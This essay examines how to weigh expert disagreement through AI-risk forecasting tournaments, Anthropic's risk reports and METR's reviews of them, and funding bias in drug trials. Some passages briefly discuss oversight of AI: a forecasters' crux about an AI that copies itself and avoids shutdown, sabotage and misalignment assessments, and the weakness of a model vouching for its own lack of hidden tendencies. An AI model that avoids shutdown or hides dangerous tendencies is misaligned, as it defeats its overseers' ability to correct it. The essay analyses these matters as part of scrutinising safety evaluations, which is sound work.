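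The method may also penalise any minority. People often expect others to think as they do, so those with unusual opinions tend to predict the group badly. In this tournament the unusual opinions were the high estimates. If nearly everyone had put the risk at 20%, the people who said 0.1% would have scored low for the same reason.

Hadshar mentions some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The superforecasters outscored the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may simply know each other's habits.

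Karger and colleagues find signs of poor reasoning among the people most worried about AI. These people overestimated how high other participants' forecasts would be, and their own forecasts were especially extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their opinions when their forecasts won't be tested soon. The overestimates are an independent reason to doubt the worried group, because they were mistakes whether or not AI is dangerous. They are only a modest reason, since people can misjudge other participants without misjudging AI. Counting the extreme forecasts against the worried group, however, assumes that the group is wrong about AI. If AI will be safe for ten years and then very dangerous, an accurate forecaster would also give moderate figures for the near future and extreme ones for 2100.

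### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which gave both groups a shared track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

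But the typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas. One predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving figures or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The two groups did differ on the speed of AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual results on four tests.

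| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four results as separate tests, the experts' four probabilities multiply to about 0.2% and the superforecasters' to about 0.003%, which favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results may reflect one development, the rapid improvement of language models, just as Beth's five answers might all have followed from one premise. If the results amount to a single test of average strength, they favour the experts by a little under 3 to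 1.

On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the experts overestimated by more. So in both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which helped them where progress was slow and hurt them where it was fast. Tournaments about the next year or two may select for this habit, given how well the no-change formula did. If so, a superforecaster's record partly reflects a habit of expecting things to stay the same, and it would be least useful for judging whether the world is about to change completely.

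The Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about AI, or any other long-run danger, than the least accurate quarter.

This means that neither side can yet claim to be the better forecasters. Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions, because these 38 questions may not have measured it well. The tournament's report also found that the people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent about 45 short-run indicators. Indicators on which both groups gave the same answer can't show which group has better judgment.

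An AI expert might reply that the four AI tests matter more here than the price of hydrogen. That seems reasonable, and it doesn't assume that AI is dangerous. But predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting whether it will kill people.

Not all good forecasters give low figures for AI. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, another forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, according to a comment on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The group is small and answered a different question from the tournament's, but the gap is too wide to come only from the wording.

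### Eight weeks of argument

Comment threads and anonymous teammates may have kept people from changing their minds in 2022, in which case a better format might have helped. In April and May 2023 the Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and gave them eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in a summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

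The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community. At the start, the median sceptic saw a 0.10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw a 25% chance. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

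Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started giving AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

Neither side could easily explain the disagreement by saying that the other hadn't understood the arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other's case well. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought their views together.

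The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent with those figures, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09% if there is no such finding. The sceptics therefore thought there was about a 99% chance that the answer would barely change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points on average.

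The groups were much closer on some other questions. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

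A large part of the disagreement is therefore about when advanced AI will arrive, but not all of it. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human workers would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the rest of the disagreement to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. Either side could judge the other less reliable for starting in the wrong place, but that would repeat what Ann did to Beth, because the starting points are also in dispute.

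Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found something similar in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break the speakers' arguments into premises, and compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe almost certain, describe current AI in much the same way, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. This makes the dispute harder for an onlooker to judge, because present facts are the easiest premises to check.

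The tournament's sceptics argued, for example, that killing everyone would be extremely difficult in practice, that people would fight back, and that millions live in places too remote to be worth attacking. Some people who are worried about AI think the critics have hardly any arguments. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes eminent scientists who dismiss the concerns "without articulating much in the way of counterargument". If that is true of a particular scientist, it is a fair reason to give the scientist's opinion less weight, but it wasn't true of the tournament's sceptics.

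Both groups in the 2023 project also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers are responding to new evidence, but not if they are only following one another.

### Forecasts from 2026

In 2025 the Institute began regularly surveying a larger group that included AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results that November. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of warnings from the heads of AI companies that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was imminent.

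The superforecasters on the panel have since moved closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart to a question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap by about half.

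On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median year for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability is 2028, and the experts' is 2030. The Institute also asked when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. These two dates are predictions about the panel's future opinion, so they have the same weakness as reciprocal scoring.

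Events probably did more than debate to bring this about. Superforecasters barely changed their opinions during months of argument in 2022 and 2023, but those on the panel revised theirs during nine months in which AI kept improving. This reflects well on the superforecasters, because good forecasters should respond to results, and on the experts, who had been closer to the truth about AI progress.

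It is less clear whether the gap on catastrophe has closed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the summary gives figures only for the experts, whose median was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

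Both figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, when AI could do far less. Experts may have become less worried, but the 2022 group was also made up of different people, who came largely from circles that already worried about AI. Someone who wants to defer to "the experts" has to decide which experts to ask, because people who work on AI safety give very different answers from people who work on AI in general.

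### Do the worried know more?

One way to choose between groups of experts is to ask which knows the relevant theory. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew some terms from AI safety and machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about the risk from AI.

One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it. Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of the experts who knew this term well or fairly well,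 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, rather than from rejecting its premises. If so, people who worry about AI risk have a good independent reason to trust their own side more. We can test whether someone knows what instrumental convergence means without deciding whether it will happen, much as Mochizuki's supporters could set problems from the undisputed theory that came before IUT.

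But the same figures would appear if people learned the terms because they were already worried. Suppose 40 of 100 AI researchers are worried before any of them has studied AI safety theory. Half of the worried researchers then study it, but only a tenth of the others do, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 26 people who now know the theory, 20 are worried, or 77%. Of the 74 who don't, 20 are worried, or 27%. Knowledge and worry are strongly correlated, although learning the theory made nobody more worried.

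Philosophers of religion are a similar case. They know the arguments about God's existence best, and they are far more likely than other philosophers to be theists. An atheist who deferred to them would have to take theism much more seriously. But people who already believe in God have more reason to spend a career on the subject, so theism may be more common among the specialists because of who enters the field rather than because the arguments favor it. The same could be true of AI safety, since few people would spend their careers trying to prevent a disaster they didn't think could happen.

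Random assignment can separate the two explanations, and Field's survey included a small experiment that used it. Each participant read one of four short passages and rated the statements again. Three passages, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about AI or other new technologies. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Readers became slightly more worried on average, but the change could have been due to chance, and the passages had similar effects.

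This counts only slightly against the view that knowledge causes worry, because just 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 for each passage, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading a single passage for a few minutes is also a poor substitute for learning a field. The 2023 project was a much longer test, although it had no comparison group. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, came to understand the concerned group's arguments, and raised their estimate by 0.02 percentage points. The organisers had picked them for their strong disagreement, though, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

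The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. People who know the safety literature and reject it may have seen little point in replying, which would make the link between knowledge and worry look stronger than it is. Judging by Field's percentages, only about eight participants were safety researchers, and most of these came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their answers were very different from everyone else's, but eight people from similar backgrounds can't tell us much about safety researchers in general.

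Knowledge and worry were only weakly linked. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. People can also know the idea without knowing the term. Most participants were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means.

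The safety researchers in the survey knew less than the others about machine learning, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields, which model how many uncertain quantities depend on one another. A sceptic could say that the worried don't understand the systems they worry about, just as the worried say that sceptics don't know the theory. Both charges can be checked without settling whether AI is dangerous, but someone still has to decide which kind of knowledge matters more. Sceptics tend to think that existing systems are the best guide to future ones, while the worried tend to think that future systems will behave in new ways. If each side favours the kind of knowledge that fits its own opinion, that choice begs the question, even though testing people for the knowledge doesn't.

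A better study would record what students think about AI risk before they know anything about safety research, randomly assign some of them to a long course on it, and ask all of them again afterwards, including those who dropped out. This would show whether learning the theory makes people more worried, but not whether the theory is true, since a course can persuade people of something false.

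## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews by METR

The tournament's forecasters were arguing about the year 2100, but an AI developer and an outside reviewer can check much more of a disagreement about models already in use. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes risk reports in which it argues how much danger its models pose. METR, the non-profit model tester whose findings were a crux for the forecasters in 2023, has reviewed parts of these reports since 2025.

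Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the argument, which slightly lowered the reviewers' confidence. On many points, the reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering them in good faith.

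Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under a new version of the company's safety policy. It covered four risks: AI models sabotaging the organisations that use them, AI automating research in important fields, AI helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, and AI helping them make new ones. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest rating it gave any of the four. It also argued that its continued work on AI passed a cost-benefit test for society because all four risks were low. Anthropic therefore needed low ratings to justify this work, which gives outsiders a reason to check the ratings, but not a reason to think any of them wrong.

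The worry about automated research is that AI could speed up science and technology enough to upset the balance of power. A government that got far ahead might gain new ways to wage war or watch its citizens, and AIs with dangerous goals might use the new technology themselves. Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to being able to do all the work that research requires. It focused on AI research, the field it knows best, and treated the model's ability there as an early sign of what the model could do in other fields.

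### Sixteen staff and one question

Anthropic had automated tests for this, but Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of them. It scored at or near the maximum on most of the tasks in one research set. On another set, it scored 0.613. If it had scored below 0.6, Anthropic would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher.

A score above 0.6 didn't show that the model matched an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic didn't conclude that it did. The test could only show that a model fell short, by scoring below that line. If Anthropic had settled on that meaning before it saw the score, it wasn't begging the question, even though it may look as if it threw out the test for giving the wrong answer. But it did have one less reason to call the risk very low.

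It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. The staff said it had "raw power" but lacked taste, and that it couldn't manage week-long tasks with unclear goals. Their estimates of how much it had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

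METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest answer was far too broad. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would both have ticked "unlikely". METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. This is a dispute about inference, since both sides agree on what the form offered. We can settle it in METR's favour without deciding whether METR or Anthropic is the better judge of AI, because a person who ticked "unlikely" could have meant 49%, which isn't "very low".

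A unanimous vote of "unlikely" would still have suggested that the staff's average estimate was well below 45%. Suppose the estimates averaged 45%, and about two-thirds of them lay within 10 points of that average. Each person would then have a 69% chance of ticking "unlikely". If they answered independently, the chance that all 15 would do so would be only 0.4%. The real chance would be higher, since colleagues influence one another.

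But the staff weren't unanimous at first. Eleven of the 16 (69%) ticked "unlikely" and five gave a higher answer, which is exactly the split we would expect if the average estimate was 45%. So the first answers fit a model that might well be able to replace a junior researcher, while the final ones fit a model that probably can't. Which of these we should believe depends almost entirely on what happened to those five answers.

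### Asking only the people who gave high answers

Anthropic messaged the five directly to clarify what they had meant, but didn't follow up with the other eleven. It reported that the five either had been thinking of "an easier or different threshold" or, on reflection, thought less of the model's abilities.

Anthropic asked the people who said the model could replace a researcher what they had meant. They knew this better than anyone, and they could have stood by their answers. If someone thought the question was about something easier, that is a good reason to set their answer aside, whether or not the model can replace a researcher. To that extent, Anthropic was clarifying the answers, not dismissing them. It would have been making Vera's argument if it had started from the belief that the model can't replace a researcher and concluded that anyone who disagreed must have misread the question.

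Anthropic chose whom to question by looking at their answers, which can bias the result. Suppose that 4 of the 16 respondents would have given a chance of at least 50% if they had read the question carefully. Two of those four think it is about something harder and answer "unlikely". Of the other 12, three think it is about something easier and give a high answer. The survey then has five high answers and eleven low ones, as the real one did. If the company questions only the five, three correct themselves and the result becomes 14 low answers to 2 high. If it questions everybody, the result is 12 to 4. Every correction is right in both cases, but questioning only the five misses the two people who wrongly gave low answers.

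Anthropic's explanation of the high answers is a reason to check the low ones. If several of the 16 people misunderstood the question in one direction, the question was probably confusing, and others may have misunderstood it in the opposite direction.

Anthropic was using the survey to rule out a danger, so the worse mistake would have been a wrong "unlikely". By following up only the alarming answers, it checked only for mistakes of the other kind. That can be reasonable in other cases, as when a building manager investigates only the smoke alarms that go off. Here it would have been better to ask all 16 respondents to explain their answers, preferably through someone who hadn't seen them.

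METR raised a different worry, that people may feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than on a form. It said it had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them. It classed the follow-ups as a minor issue. That seems fair about the pressure, but it may understate the effect of asking only five people.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who didn't believe the model met the threshold. This came closer to dismissal. Anthropic may have been right that the person had a different question in mind, and their written comments could have shown this without anyone assuming how capable the model was. But that would only justify discarding the answer, because it doesn't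 show what the person would have said to the question Anthropic meant to ask.

METR said the accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. This was a disagreement about a fact, and the survey records settled it. The episode is also evidence about Anthropic's honesty, because the company disclosed both awkward facts itself. It reported the five high answers in its system card, the technical document published with the model, and told METR about the missing answer when asked about the survey.

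On 27 April, METR shared with Anthropic two versions of its review of the report on automated research. The original reviewed the report as it stood, and the updated one assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the 16 staff and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR recommends reading the original, which is good practice because a reader who saw only the updated version would find no issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence and might overrate the care that went into the first draft. METR (2026) had also written two versions of a review in March, when Anthropic was revising a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

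### How good were the staff as judges?

Several of METR's other objections were about the people who answered the survey. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the next level in Anthropic's system of safety levels, and its opening line told staff that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might nudge people towards low answers. It also thought 16 responses were too few, though it called both issues minor.

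METR was more concerned about whether staff could answer the question at all. It has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, which made it doubt that people are well calibrated about AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with a model could say how much better the model might become with improved software.

This judgment about reliability is fair because METR had grounds for it before anyone asked about Opus 4.6, and because it would apply equally to staff who thought the model could replace a researcher. For the same reason, if the staff are poor judges of AI's effect on their work, they may have overestimated the model as easily as underestimated it. The objection therefore weakens the survey as evidence that the risk is low, but doesn't show that the risk is high.

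### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it didn't

METR graded the main claims in Anthropic's report on three scales: whether Anthropic had presented the information clearly, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim after considering all the evidence it had. The table gives the updated review's grades for reasoning and agreement on four of the claims.

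| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| It would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

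METR accepts Anthropic's starting point and its conclusion, but isn't sure that the conclusion follows from the starting point. An AI that can't do everything a researcher does might still speed up research enormously. METR gives the example of AI that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses all the results while people only choose the direction. That could be enough to cause the harms Anthropic described, even without full automation.

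This dispute is also about inference, and readers can check it against Anthropic's own words. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic describes the dangerous ability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Its evidence was mostly about full automation. For dramatic acceleration, it had a chart-based estimate that progress had been fairly steady over the past year, and it had low confidence in that estimate.

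METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early sign of what models can do in other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right, but said the argument should ideally be based on comparing early signs of automation across fields. METR said it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate the question in depth. This admission helped readers see which of its opinions deserved more weight.

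METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

The absence of such reports can be quite strong evidence. Suppose someone initially sees a 10% chance that a model can automate a whole field, and an 80% chance that credible reports would appear within a few months if it could. If none appear in that time, the chance that the model can automate the field should fall to about 2%. This reasoning doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's staff. But it works only after outsiders have used a model for some time, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on it when it released Opus 4.6.

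A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still fault the argument for it, just as Vera can misread the inflation figures and still be right that rates will fall. Grading the two separately stops a reviewer from treating agreement as a sign of good work. If METR had marked Anthropic's reasoning up because it liked the conclusion, it would have been acting like the simulated scientists who trusted colleagues for agreeing with them. Readers can take METR's agreement as evidence that Opus 4.6 was probably safe in this respect, but the poor grade for reasoning is a reason not to expect the same method to give the right answer about the next model.

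In the same review, METR agreed with Anthropic but also found the evidence inadequate, so someone who hears only one of these will get the wrong idea.

### The August report

Anthropic's next risk report, published in mid-August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because the model had outgrown the company's best tests. The rating had actually gone up, since February's overall rating was "very low". The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic had used both "low" and "very low" for this risk in February.

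The rating in the section on sabotage, now called "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", also rose from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. After hearing from Anthropic, they clarified some wording and improved part of their method, but didn't change any conclusions. Reviewers in this position can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in the report, but not whether the company left evidence out.

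Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists in its contents a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. Claude's approval would be worth very little, because the assessment is about whether models like Claude have hidden dangerous tendencies, and anyone who relies on that approval has to assume that Claude doesn't have them. Criticism from Claude could be more useful, because people can check whether an objection is sound without trusting whoever raised it.

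In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the August report somewhat improved his opinion of Anthropic, although he found parts of it alarming. He would have expected the company to make mistakes at least as bad as the ones it reported, but not to disclose them all publicly. One mistake was an unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons.

An embarrassing admission is an independent reason to trust the honesty of whoever makes it, because we can recognise it without knowing how dangerous the models are. Mowshowitz adds the proviso that Anthropic mustn't be silently leaving out the worst. A company can also be candid and wrong, like Nora's honest but incompetent doctor. Admitting to an eleven-month gap that nobody noticed is good evidence of candour, but the failure to notice it counts against the company's competence.

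### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research from mainly whether a model could replace a junior researcher to how fast its models were improving. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic "observe or expect" its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI automation, and not just more computing power or other inputs, is plausibly the reason.

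This threshold covers what METR said in the spring was missing, since AI could double the speed of progress long before it did all the work. It is meant to give early warning, so crossing it doesn't mean a catastrophe is likely.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

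METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. For this review, METR saw the private report and a lot of other unpublished data.

METR and Anthropic were much closer in their views than they appeared in the public report. METR said it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had said nearly the same thing in private. They had the same figures but disagreed about how to summarise an estimate that fell almost on the threshold.

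The public sentence left out how likely it was to be wrong, which we can illustrate with made-up numbers. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97, with about a two-thirds chance that the true factor lies within 0.3 of it. The chance that the true factor is above 2 is then 46%. If we lower the estimate to 1.85 to allow for Anthropic's suspicion that it was too high, that chance falls to 31%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is the better guess in both cases, but few readers would realize that its chance of being wrong might be about one in three.

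The February survey lost information in the same way. Staff who saw a 49% chance had to tick "unlikely", and Anthropic then reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Both times, Anthropic publicly reported a probability not far from even as a plain no. METR's complaint about the August report again concerned inference, and again readers can see that it is right without judging which organisation is more reliable. They can compare Anthropic's public sentence with its private one, although they could do so only after METR had published its review.

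### Expecting a doubling and observing one

In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR replied on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. She was giving her own opinion and had seen only the public evidence. She relied on her colleagues' separate study of research speed, which had just found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

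Cotra and Anthropic could disagree about this while accepting the same measurements, because the threshold's wording can be interpreted in different ways. It compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace in the past. METR's study used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Suppose a model's score had risen by an average of 10 points a year over such a period, but by 12 points a year during its best long stretch. A new pace of 20 points a year would be 2 times the average but only 1.67 times the fastest pace. People applying the threshold must also decide how long a stretch must last to count as sustained, and when AI began to contribute "much".

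The word "expect" is even more ambiguous. The threshold, as Cotra reports it, has no date, so it could apply whether a company expects its progress to double next month or in three years. It's also unclear how sure the company has to be. METR's finding that a crossing was "plausible" in July doesn't mean that anyone should have expected one, so METR and Anthropic could both have been right about the summer.

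On 10 November Anthropic amended its S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not its observations of current models. Under the threshold's wording, an expectation is enough. This ended the disagreement with Cotra about whether the threshold applied, without either side having to accept that the other was the better judge.

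METR's review didn't settle whether the pace of progress has already doubled. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa reports that METR's team wasn't unanimous and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This part of the dispute is about facts, and better measurements could narrow it.

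Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to modify its thresholds as its models cross them. Outsiders can test a charge like this without judging the company's character, by applying the old and new wording to the same model and comparing the results. Anthropic did change the threshold between February and August, but it announced within about four months that it had met the new one. The change also replaced "dramatically accelerate" with a number, which makes it easier for others to say when Anthropic is wrong. If the company now raised the number to three, Mowshowitz would have a much stronger case.

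Anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic has already observed a doubling has to decide how far to trust METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. There is one independent reason to take their finding seriously. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's team hadn't expected AI to be speeding up research substantially, so the result is hard to attribute to confirmation bias.

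## Outside assessors inside AI companies, and what money and access show

METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before depends largely on evidence that outsiders can't see. Outsiders can still ask who funds METR, who its staff know, what Anthropic showed METR and what METR was free to publish. The answers don't depend on how fast AI is improving, so they could be independent grounds for trusting METR more or less. Deciding how much weight to give them is harder. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers have spent decades comparing company-funded studies with others.

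### Who paid for the drug trial

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials identify the funder, so researchers can sort trials of drugs or devices by funding and see which group favours the product more often. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation known for its careful reviews of medical evidence, combined 75 of these comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They did no worse on the standard checks for weak methods, so poor methods of that kind can't explain the gap.

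A company could reply that its trials go well because it tests better products, since it has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug that failed in the laboratory. The ratio alone can't settle this, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose fair trials give favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, and half the drugs in independent trials work. Half of the independent trials will then be favourable, and if company trials are 1.27 times as likely to be favourable, 63.5% of them will be.

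That could happen because bias raises the 80% to 87% and the 20% to 40%, or because company trials are perfectly fair and 72.5% of the drugs in them work. A drug with a favourable independent trial has an 80% chance of working. With a favourable company trial, the chance is 69% in the first case and 91% in the second.

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare studies of the same product. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compares reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry favoured the drinks, compared with one of the ten funded by governments or non-profits. Better products can't explain this difference, because all the reviews were about the same kind of drink. But the sample is tiny. If the four favourable results had fallen at random among the 14 reviews,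 at least three would have been in industry-funded reviews about 4% of the time.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looks at trials with at least some company funding. Of those funded only by companies, 92.1% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Companies may keep their most promising products for trials they fund alone, so this gap has the same two explanations. More open trials didn't report less favourable results. Of the trials that made their full protocol available, 89.7% had favourable results, compared with 84.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

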